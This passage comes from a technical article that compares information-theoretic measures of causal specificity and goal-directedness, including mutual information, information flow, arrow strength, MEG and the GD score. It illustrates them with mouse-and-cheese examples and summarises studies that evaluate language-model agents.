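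Unlike the ratio and causal power, mutual information gives the same value for left turns and right turns. It also avoids the dilution that affects the difference. If the experimenter records each move together with the result of an unrelated coin toss, the even mouse still scores 0.278 bits. However, estimates from few trials are too high on average. Over 100 trials, a mouse that chose among eight arms at random would typically have an estimated score of a few tenths of a bit instead of zero.

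One-to-one specificity needs a different formula. The variation of information adds up the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

H(C | E) + H(E | C)

The first term measures how uncertain an observer would be about the cheese after seeing the mouse's move, and the second measures how uncertain an observer would be about the move after seeing the cheese. The sum is 0 when causes and effects match one to one, and a higher sum means less specificity. The table below assumes that every setting of the cheese is equally likely.

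| | Mutual information (bits) | Variation of information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cage mouse, cheese behind the hatch or not | 1 | 0 |
| Even mouse | 0.278 | 1.44 |
| Lopsided mouse | 0.396 | 1.09 |
| Maze mouse, always chooses the right arm | 3 | 0 |
| Maze mouse, chooses the right arm 80% of the time | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Maze mouse, goes to arm 1 for cheese in arms 1 to 4 and arm 5 for the rest | 1 | 2 |

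The maze mouse that is right 80% of the time scores about six times as many bits as the even mouse, which is right equally often. But it does worse on one-to-one specificity, because its mistakes are spread evenly over the seven other arms. The mouse in the last row has the same mutual information as the cage mouse, but its move leaves four possible places for the cheese.

### How often the cheese is on each side

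Griffiths and colleagues found that specificity is not well defined until each setting of the cause is given a probability. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 99% of trials, the even mouse's score falls from 0.278 to about 0.012 bits, although its policy is the same. A mouse that shifted by only 20 percentage points, going left 60% or 40% of the time, would score 0.029 bits if a fair coin toss decided where the cheese went, so it would appear to respond more than twice as much as the even mouse.

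Schamberg and colleagues explain the reason with a lottery. Winning the lottery has a large effect on how much a person spends, but the lottery has almost no effect on spending in general, because hardly anybody wins. Mutual information measures the second effect, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the cause. When the cheese is on the left 99% of the time, that entropy is only 0.081 bits, so even a mouse that always found the cheese could not score higher.

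Schamberg and colleagues suggest measuring the information from each setting separately. They compare the distribution of behaviour under one setting with the distribution over all trials, using relative entropy. This is the number of extra bits needed to record the data with a code designed for the wrong distribution:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(e) log₂ [P(e) / Q(e)]

For the even mouse in the 99% corridor, cheese on the left provides about 0.0002 bits and cheese on the right provides 1.17 bits. Their weighted average is the original 0.012 bits. Unlike the average, the separate figures show that the mouse responds clearly to the unusual event, but they still depend on how unusual that event is.

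A dispute in biology depends on the same choice. Biologists often single out DNA as the cause that determines which proteins a cell makes. A rival cause is alternative splicing, in which a cell makes different proteins from one gene by cutting and joining its copied message in different ways. Weber reports that Griffiths and colleagues calculated the specificity of the variation actually present among the neurons of a fruit fly's brain. For the gene DSCAM, which has 38,016 splice variants, splicing scored 15.2 bits. DNA scored 0 because they assumed every neuron had the same DNA.

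Weber objects that Griffiths and colleagues meant to use actual frequencies but, for lack of data, treated all the splice variants as equally common. Weber also argues that even with perfect data, comparisons across contexts would be difficult because actual frequencies vary so much between populations. Counting every possible setting is no better, because some possibilities are absurd. For example, splicing machinery that recognised a different sequence after each cut would produce a vast number of new variants, but this never happens.

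Weber solves this by counting only the settings that biologically normal interventions could produce. Such an intervention must have a reasonable chance of occurring naturally and leave the rest of the organism working normally. He considers a protein of 333 amino acids and allows changes at any two positions, which could happen within a few generations. This gives DNA a specificity of 24.4 bits, well above the 15.2 bits for splicing. DNA's specificity would be about 1,440 bits if every possible sequence were allowed.

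This is a sensible way to decide which settings to include, but it doesn't determine how often each should occur. The figure of 24.4 bits is calculated as if every pair of changes were equally likely. In a real population, most offspring would have neither change, so the entropy would be far lower. For animals, Weber's criterion would allow an experimenter to move cheese between places where a mouse might come across it, but would probably exclude Hershberger's retreating food cup, even though that experiment was informative because it was unnatural.

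Another option is to use whichever distribution gives the highest score. Engineers call that score the channel capacity. For the even mouse it is 0.278 bits, with the cheese on each side half the time. For the lopsided mouse it is 0.407 bits, with the cheese on the right in about 41% of trials. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, describe capacity as potential influence and mutual information as factual influence. They prefer mutual information because capacity can depend on settings that rarely or never occur, and observers have little data on those. This matters less in the laboratory, where an experimenter who decides where the cheese goes can run enough trials of each kind.

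The right distribution therefore depends on the purpose. To compare two agents, the experimenter should use the same distribution for both and report it. To find out how much of an animal's behaviour in its own habitat depends on where food is, the experimenter should use the frequencies found in that habitat.

### Shares of variance

Researchers also describe the strength of a cause as a share of variance, as when they say that genes account for half the variation in some trait. In the corridor, we can score a left turn as 1 and a right turn as 0. Some of the variance in these scores occurs among trials with the cheese in the same place, and the rest arises because the mouse's average score changes when the cheese moves. The cheese's share is the variance due to moving the cheese divided by the total variance.

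| | Cheese on the left in 50% of trials | In 99% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mouse, share of variance | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Lopsided mouse, share of variance | 43% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Even mouse, mutual information | 0.278 bits | 0.012 bits | 0.012 bits |
| Lopsided mouse, mutual information | 0.396 bits | 0.043 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Difference for both mice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both mice keep the same policy throughout the table. When the cheese is nearly always on the left, the lopsided mouse nearly always goes left. Its few right turns all happen when the cheese is on the right, so the cheese explains most of a very small variance. When the cheese is nearly always on the right, the mouse goes left 40% of the time for no reason the experimenter can see, and the cheese explains almost none of the variance. The claim that the cheese accounts for 60% of the lopsided mouse's behaviour therefore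 depends on how often the experimenter puts the cheese on each side, as well as on the mouse.

With several causes, the shares may not add up. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, note that the usual analysis of variance relies on a special case in which the causes are independent and their effects add, citing the biologist Richard Lewontin and the philosopher Robert Northcott. If two causes interact, the effect of one depends on the setting of the other, so there may be no single correct way to divide the total between them.

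### Information flow

Mutual information is symmetric, and it doesn't distinguish causes from things that are merely correlated with the behaviour. Suppose the experimenter always lights the lamp beside the cheese, and the even mouse ignores it. An observer who knew only which lamp was lit could predict the mouse's move as well as one who knew where the cheese was, so the lamp would score 0.278 bits.

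Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani corrected this with a measure called information flow, which Schamberg and colleagues describe. They take the formula for mutual information and replace each observed probability of the effect with its probability under an intervention:

I(C → E) = Σ P(c) Σ P(e | do(c)) log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P*(e)]

The notation do(c) means the experimenter sets C to c, and P*(e) is the average of P(e | do(c)) over the settings. The outer sum runs over the settings of the cause and the inner sum over the values of the effect. If the experimenter sets the lamp by hand, the even mouse's behaviour stays the same, so the flow from the lamp is 0. The flow from the cheese is still 0.278 bits, because a coin already decides where the cheese goes.

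For a mouse that follows the light, the flow from the lamp is 0.278 bits. Janzing and colleagues (2021) instead measure what a variable adds to what it inherits. In their example, a delay to train A makes train B late, which makes train C late. Getting B to arrive on time would help C, even if B had added no delay of its own. Similarly, the light-following mouse depends completely on a lamp that always marks the cheese, but the lamp's own contribution is 0 because it only passes on where the cheese is.

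Information flow can also miss a cause that matters. Suppose a second coin flip determines whether the corridor is straight or crossed. In the crossed corridor, each door leads to the opposite end. The mouse can see both the cheese and the layout, and always chooses the door that leads to the cheese.

| Cheese | Corridor | Door the mouse chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Straight | Left |
| Left | Crossed | Right |
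| Right | Straight | Right |
| Right | Crossed | Left |

This pattern is an exclusive-or, because the mouse takes the right-hand door when the cheese is on the right or the corridor is crossed, but not both. Wherever the cheese is, the mouse takes the left-hand door half the time. The difference, the share of variance, the mutual information and the information flow from the cheese to the door are all 0, even though the mouse gets the cheese on every trial.

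One remedy is to record which end the mouse reaches instead of which door it chooses. The mutual information is then 1 bit, but the experimenter has to know in advance which description of the behaviour reveals the pattern. Another remedy is to hold the corridor fixed. Within each layout, straight or crossed, the cheese's position completely determines the door, so the mutual information given the layout is 1 bit.

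### Cutting an arrow

In their 2013 paper, Janzing and colleagues propose a measure for a single arrow in a causal graph. They think of the arrow as a wire that carries the value of the cause to the mechanism behind the effect, and measure how much changes when somebody cuts it. For the arrow from the cheese to the door, the calculation goes as follows:

1. **Record the original distribution.** With two fair coins, each of the four rows in the table above has a probability of 1/4.
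2. **Cut the arrow.** The mouse still sees the layout of the corridor but no longer receives information about where the cheese is.
3. **Feed in an independent copy.** In place of the real position, the mouse receives a position drawn at random with the same frequencies. A screen could show it where the cheese was on some other trial, chosen at random.
4. **Work out the new distribution.** The mouse now chooses each door half the time, whatever the real position and the layout. There are eight combinations of cheese, corridor and door, each with a probability of 1/8.
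5. **Take the relative entropy between the two distributions.** Only the four original combinations count, because the other four never occurred before the cut. The result is 4 × 1/4 × log₂[(1/4)/(1/8)], which is 1 bit.

For an effect E with causes C and Z, the general formula is:

Strength of C → E = Σ P(c, z, e) log₂ [P(e | c, z) / P_cut(e | z)]

P_cut(e | z) = Σ P(e | c′, z) P(c′)

Cutting an arrow also makes sense outside the laboratory. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that works less well for older people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection would mean giving out the same number of doses at random.

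They based their choice of formula on a list of requirements. If two variables are connected only by one arrow, the arrow's strength should equal their mutual information. If an arrow has zero strength, removing it should leave a graph that still fits the data. The strength should depend only on how the effect responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed together, so how the cheese got there should be irrelevant. The strength should also never be less than the mutual information between cause and effect given the effect's other causes.

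The arrow's strength can be greater than this last quantity when the causes are correlated. Suppose the experimenter crosses the corridor whenever the cheese is on the right and leaves it straight whenever the cheese is on the left. The left door is then always correct. In the table below, a mismatch is a trial that breaks this rule.

| Trials with a mismatch | Mutual information given the corridor | Extra term | Strength of the arrow |
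|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 0% | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra term is the relative entropy between the mouse's actual door choices, given the layout, and the choices it would make after the cut. Janzing and colleagues prove that the two columns always add up to the strength of the arrow, and that the extra term is 0 when the causes are independent. When there are no mismatches, an observer can already infer the cheese's position from the layout, so learning it adds nothing. The mouse would still choose the wrong door half the time if it received a random position.

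Holding the corridor fixed in the information flow formula doesn't solve this problem. With 10% mismatches, the flow is 0.47 bits if the experimenter sets the corridor first and then places the cheese to match, but 1 bit if the experimenter places the cheese first and then adjusts the corridor. The mouse sees the same mix of trials and follows the same policy either way, which is a good reason to prefer the strength of the arrow.

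The arrow measure requires more knowledge, though. A mouse in the corridor with no mismatches always goes through the left door, and so would a mouse with a habit of turning left. The arrow from the cheese has a strength of 1 bit for the first mouse and 0 for the second. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know what each would do in combinations that never occur, such as cheese on the right in a straight corridor. Janzing and colleagues assume these responses are known and say that observation alone cannot supply them, so in practice the experimenter has to run the missing trials.

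Schamberg and colleagues raise a different objection, using the example of the contraceptive pill, which has two opposite effects on the risk of thrombosis. If these cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the overall risk, but the strength of the arrows would still be positive because each pathway has an effect. The measure therefore doesn't suit an experimenter who wants to know the total effect of changing an outcome. It also depends on frequencies as much as mutual information does. In the plain corridor the two measures are equal, so the even mouse again scores 0.012 bits when the cheese is on the left 99% of the time.

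### Control over behaviour

Somebody who wants to use cheese to steer a mouse has a practical question: if I decide where the cheese goes, how much more certain will I be about what the mouse does? Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, study a measure of this kind of control. The experimenter first chooses an intervention protocol, which says how often to impose each setting. The causal entropy is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains after these interventions, and the causal information gain is the reduction from the uncertainty before anyone intervened:

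Causal information gain = H(E) − average of H(E | do(c)) over the protocol

Information flow compares behaviour under each setting with average behaviour under all the settings, so it cannot be negative. Causal information gain starts instead from behaviour in ordinary circumstances, and can be negative. Suppose the lopsided mouse's cheese is normally on the left 99% of the time. The mouse almost always goes left, and the uncertainty about its move is only 0.053 bits. If the experimenter starts placing the cheese by a coin toss, the uncertainty averages 0.485 bits, even when the observer knows where the cheese is. The gain is about −0.43 bits. The mouse is less predictable because the cheese is now often on the side where the mouse is unreliable.

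Simoes and colleagues also show that control can increase along a chain of causes. For example, a mouse might always run to the right when the cheese is on the right, but be equally likely to walk or run to the left when it is on the left. Before the experimenter intervenes, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so there are 1.5 bits of uncertainty about how the mouse will move and 1 bit about where it will end up. Putting the cheese on the left reduces these to 1 bit and 0 bits, so the experimenter gains half a bit of information about the movement and one bit about the destination.

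This pattern is common in goal-directed behaviour, where an agent reaches the same end by various means. The difference measure wouldn't show it along a single chain, because the differences for the links multiply and the product cannot exceed any of them. Still, a high score for the destination only hints at a goal, since a ball dropped into a funnel also ends up in the same place by many routes.

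### Seeking, avoiding and following a cue

None of these measures shows the direction of a response. Suppose the experimenter replaces the cheese with the smell of a cat, and the mouse goes to the opposite end on 80% of trials. The smell scores 0.278 bits, the same as the cheese did for the even mouse. Mutual information depends on how well one variable predicts another, so swapping "left" and "right" in the record of the mouse's moves leaves it unchanged. The same holds for information flow, the strength of an arrow and causal information gain. The difference does show direction, since it is 0.6 for the cheese and −0.6 for the cat smell. An experimenter who reports bits should also report the probabilities used to calculate them.

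The direction in which an agent moves does not always match whether it wants or avoids an outcome. A mouse that wants cheese will set off through the door farther from it if the mouse understands that the crossed corridor leads from that door to the cheese.

Measuring in bits doesn't distinguish a goal from a cue any better. If a mouse follows the lamp 80% of the time simply because light attracts it, the lamp gets the same score as the cheese does for the even mouse. Hiding the cheese and lighting the lamp at the wrong end doesn't separate the scores, because the lamp provides 0.278 bits whether the mouse keeps following the light on 80% of trials or learns to go the other way on 80% of them.

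## How much behaviour a goal predicts

Goal-directedness scores start from a guess about what the agent is after, whereas measures in bits start from a fact about the world, such as where the cheese is. In one such score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), MacDermott and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying an animal or a machine has goals when this helps us predict what it does.

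### From a guess to a score

"The mouse wants cheese" doesn't yet predict anything definite. A perfect mouse would get the cheese every time, but the even mouse, which goes to the cheese on 80% of trials, would refute that prediction with its first mistake. MEG therefore allows for every level of competence, in four steps:

1. **Choose a utility function.** This is a rule that gives each result a number for how good it is. For the mouse, getting the cheese can count as +1 and missing it as −1.
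2. **Build a model for each average utility that a mouse could attain.** Many policies get the cheese 80% of the time. The model is the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. **Find the model that best predicts the mouse.** The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did.
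4. **Subtract what guessing would achieve.** Guessing means giving every available action the same probability.

As a formula:

MEG = max over models of Σ average of [log P_model(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The sum is over the agent's decisions, and the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. Here d is the action, s is what the agent observes and n is the number of actions available. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

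For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

P_model(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is the average utility of action d in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions. β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the modelled agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to choosing the best action every time.

For the even mouse, the model goes towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)]. This equals 0.8 when β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The even mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69 nats.

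A computer can find β by trial and error. It starts with some value and compares the model's average utility with the agent's, then raises β if the model's average is too low and lowers β if it is too high. The even mouse averages 0.6, while the model averages 0 at β = 0 and 0.76 at β = 1, so the best β lies between 0 and 1. This method always leads to the best value because the accuracy of the prediction has a single peak as β varies.

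When an agent makes many decisions in a row, the value of each move depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the algorithm works backwards from the last decision. It does this with a method from inverse reinforcement learning (the study of how to infer goals from behaviour). If nobody knows what the agent might want, the algorithm can adjust the utility function along with β until the prediction stops improving. This search can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

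### Two mice with the same score

The lopsided mouse makes all its mistakes when the cheese is on the right. It scores 0.193 nats for getting the cheese, the same as the even mouse, although its mutual information is higher. The scores match because the utility function gives cheese the same value at both ends, so every model built from it must be equally reliable on both sides. The best such model for either mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

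The result changes if the utility function may also depend on which end the mouse reaches. The table gives the score, in nats, of the best utility function of each kind, and adds a mouse that always turns left.

| Utility may depend on | Even mouse | Lopsided mouse | Mouse that always turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| The end the mouse reaches | 0 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
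| Both | 0.193 | 0.357 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information, for comparison | 0.193 | 0.274 | 0 |

A mouse that likes cheese at the left-hand end more than cheese at the right-hand end would behave like the lopsided mouse, so the score rises to 0.357. This is 0.082 nats more than the mutual information because MEG compares the lopsided mouse with one that moves at random, while mutual information compares it with one that goes left 70% of the time wherever the cheese is. MEG therefore also counts the mouse's general lean to the left.

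### Four theorems

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has several properties that one would want from such a score.

**The units of utility don't affect the score.** Multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves it unchanged. A simpler method, which fixes β at 1, gives a score that depends on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, it gives an average log probability of −0.13 when the utilities are +1 and −1, and −0.018 when they are +2 and −2. MEG avoids this because doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the prediction stays the same.

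The score ranges from 0, for an agent that acts at random, to the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each one. Ten two-way choices can therefore give up to 6.9 nats. An agent reaches the maximum if it always takes the single best action or always takes the single worst one. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so totals from long and short tasks aren't comparable.

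**An agent scores 0 for anything it cannot affect.** If the experimenter delivers the cheese whatever the mouse does, every policy attains the same utility. The only model of the mouse is then the random one, which predicts its behaviour no better than guessing.

**Some means score at least as high as the ends they serve.** Suppose a mouse wants cheese only for nourishment, and its moves affect its nourishment only through the cheese. Its score for cheese must be at least as high as its score for nourishment. The proof assigns each cheese outcome a utility equal to the average value of the nourishment that follows. A mouse that maximises this utility behaves like one that maximises nourishment, so cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour at least as well as nourishment does. MacDermott and colleagues call cheese a pseudo-terminal goal in such a case.

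This last theorem lets an experimenter look for evidence of a distant goal in the nearer outcomes that lead to it. But it also means that a high score doesn't show whether the agent wants an outcome for its own sake. The even mouse shows why the theorem's condition matters. The end that the mouse reaches also lies between its move and the cheese, but the mouse scores 0 for it, because reaching the left-hand end doesn't by itself determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the mouse wants to be at different ends on different trials.

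### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one extra square up. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

One experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. For each size, it scored the best possible policy, first using the real rewards and then using a small neural network to search for a utility function that predicted the policy well.

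| Size of the goal | Score for the real rewards (nats) | Score for the utility function found by the search (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets larger, more policies reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the real rewards mostly falls for this reason, although it rises slightly at four squares. The search still finds scores above 30 because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that counts only those squares predicts the path better than the goal the policy was designed for. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the real rewards give, which shows that its results are only lower bounds.

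The other experiment made the policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the score for the real rewards was 2.4 nats. It fell to 0.2 at 50% and to almost nothing at 90%. The score from the search fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09 at the same three levels.

The score drops surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 nats to 2.4, for a policy that is still right at least nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that MEG's models make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as common at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. A model confident enough to predict the good moves would give almost no probability to a step off the cliff, so each such step would greatly lower its score. If so, MEG depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as the number.

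### Why the score is not a weight

If a mouse comes to care twice as much about cheese, its utilities double, but its MEG score stays the same. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger desire. When no other goal competes with the cheese, a mild preference that the mouse acts on reliably gets the same score as a desperate one.

The score also depends on how often the goal makes a difference. Suppose a mouse makes 100 two-way choices, a cat is waiting on one side in just one of them, and the mouse always avoids it. In the other 99 choices, the goal of avoiding the cat predicts nothing, so it scores 0.69 nats in total, or 0.007 nats per choice. The even mouse's cheese goal scores 0.19 nats per choice, about 28 times as much. Yet the first mouse might give up any amount of cheese to avoid the cat.

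Putting both goals into one utility function doesn't reveal their relative weight if they never conflict. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese in each of the 99 safe choices and avoids the cat in the other, where there is no cheese. A utility function that gives safety a thousand times as much weight as cheese predicts all of these choices, and so does one that gives it a thousandth as much. To find the relative weight, the experimenter would have to make the goals conflict, for example by putting the cheese next to the cat.

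### Where the score misleads

MacDermott and colleagues describe several limits of their measure, and the most serious may be that the score depends on which variables are chosen. A mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score for being at the left-hand end, even though it may only be following a habit. Any agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score when it is scored on its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it writes. Conversely, leaving out the variable that the agent cares about can make a very purposeful agent look aimless. They recommend treating the score as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goals.

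The score also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two almost identical policies may lead to different parts of a maze if they differ in the first move. If the goal affects the agent's choices in only one of those parts, the two scores can be far apart.

Seeking and avoiding get equal scores, as they do with mutual information. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time fits a model with β = −log 2 and also scores 0.19 nats. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to separate the two could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

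MEG can also be impractical to compute, because it requires trying out many policies in the agent's environment. A recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough, and in large environments the calculation may take too long.

### Agent or device

Chance is an easy rival to beat. A stone falls much more predictably than chance, but nobody needs to suppose that it wants to reach the ground, because the laws of motion predict its path better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does. An agent has a goal, takes the best action for that goal most of the time, and otherwise errs at random. The probability that the system is an agent comes from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds:

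P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability that all the possible agents give to the behaviour, and M_device is the same for devices.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move based on the kind of square in front of it and its last move. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two explanations, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability. A lower value means the explanation predicted the path better.

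| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A gap of 6.9 between the columns, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The long route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For that path, the device explanation scored 64.5 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, where lower is better, but an agent that could occasionally change its goal scored 30.3.

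When the triangle moves at random, the posterior probability that it is a device is 92%. This probability only compares the two explanations, and both score worse than guessing among the four directions, which would score 138.6.

This method separates the two mice that MEG could not. Suppose each mouse gets the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, with the cheese on each side ten times. The agent wants cheese and has a single error rate. The device has a separate rate for each side, which lets it fit more patterns but spreads its probability over more of them. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a probability of 0.71 that the even mouse is an agent and 0.20 that the lopsided mouse is one. The lopsided mouse's probability is lower because its errors all happen on one side, which might happen with a device but rarely would with an agent that has one error rate.

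### Allowing for ability

A mouse with poor eyesight may do its best and still find the cheese only 80% of the time. MEG gives it the same 0.19 nats as a sharp-eyed mouse that doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could have done:

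GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. For the sharp-eyed mouse, GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For the mouse whose eyesight limits it to 80%, GD is 1. A mouse that avoids the cheese gets a negative score, so the measure distinguishes seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

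Ability is the hard part to measure. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that can be divided into subtasks. They test a language model on each subtask separately, then simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in the separate tests. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a text environment with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
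|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Build the two equal towers, with random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
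| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All of these |

In Information Gathering, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. The simulation of full ability takes the errors the model made when estimating heights was its only task, adds them to the true heights and picks the two blocks that then look tallest. Suppose a random pair averages 15 cm, the simulated pair 16.8 cm and the model's actual tower 16.2 cm. GD is then the model's gain over a random pair divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

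Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though a full score is within the margin of error. Several models scored about 1 on Cognitive Effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower there than their abilities would suggest.

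The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling gave a similar order, except for some Gemini models. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

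A longer conversation alone might make a model worse at measuring. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall, although it may for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The method relies on models trying harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model also makes less effort on the small tasks, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its GD. A low GD may come from a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. GD is closer to a weight than MEG is, because it falls when an agent gives up some of its goal to save effort. But it doesn't measure how much effort the agent saved,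 so it can't give the rate at which the agent trades its goal for effort.

### Looking inside the agent

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for beliefs about location inside a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it found its way through grids with walls. It used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from the activity inside a network. The probes recovered a rough map showing the agent's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. An observer can then judge whether a move made sense given the map, which is impossible with a score based only on behaviour.

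Arghal and colleagues also ran a version of the key experiment. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves went towards the key. The 17% is close to the 15% for the imaginary agent with a key but no door, and the same caution applies, because they don't report how often the model would have crossed the key's square if the key hadn't been there.

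Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. The model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Is the goal in the agent or in the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

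Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern outcomes that the agent cannot change. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy for getting cheese. If the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, random movement is a perfect strategy for reaching black holes. MEG handles both cases by giving them a score of 0, because every policy attains the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may work, but reply that it depends on how the observer has set up the model.

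Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. Any of these goals could go into the utility function, and ordinary trials may not distinguish them. The problem also arises in practice. In CliffWorld, the narrower goal scored 33.6 nats, while the goal the policy was built for scored 16.8.

They also object that the measure treats everything around the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the best strategy quickly becomes too difficult to compute. An experimenter can still hold the second mouse's policy fixed and score the first mouse against it, but the score may change with a different opponent.

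Looking inside the agent may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. The probe did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways. But working from raw weights across separate networks is a different problem from reading one network's activity, as Arghal and colleagues did. They read off the goal's location, which doesn't by itself show that reaching it drove the model's behaviour.

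In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an observer deciding whether something is an agent has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame. Without some restriction on goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° counts as having the goal of doing so, and a rock counts as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns every outcome the same value is compatible with any behaviour.

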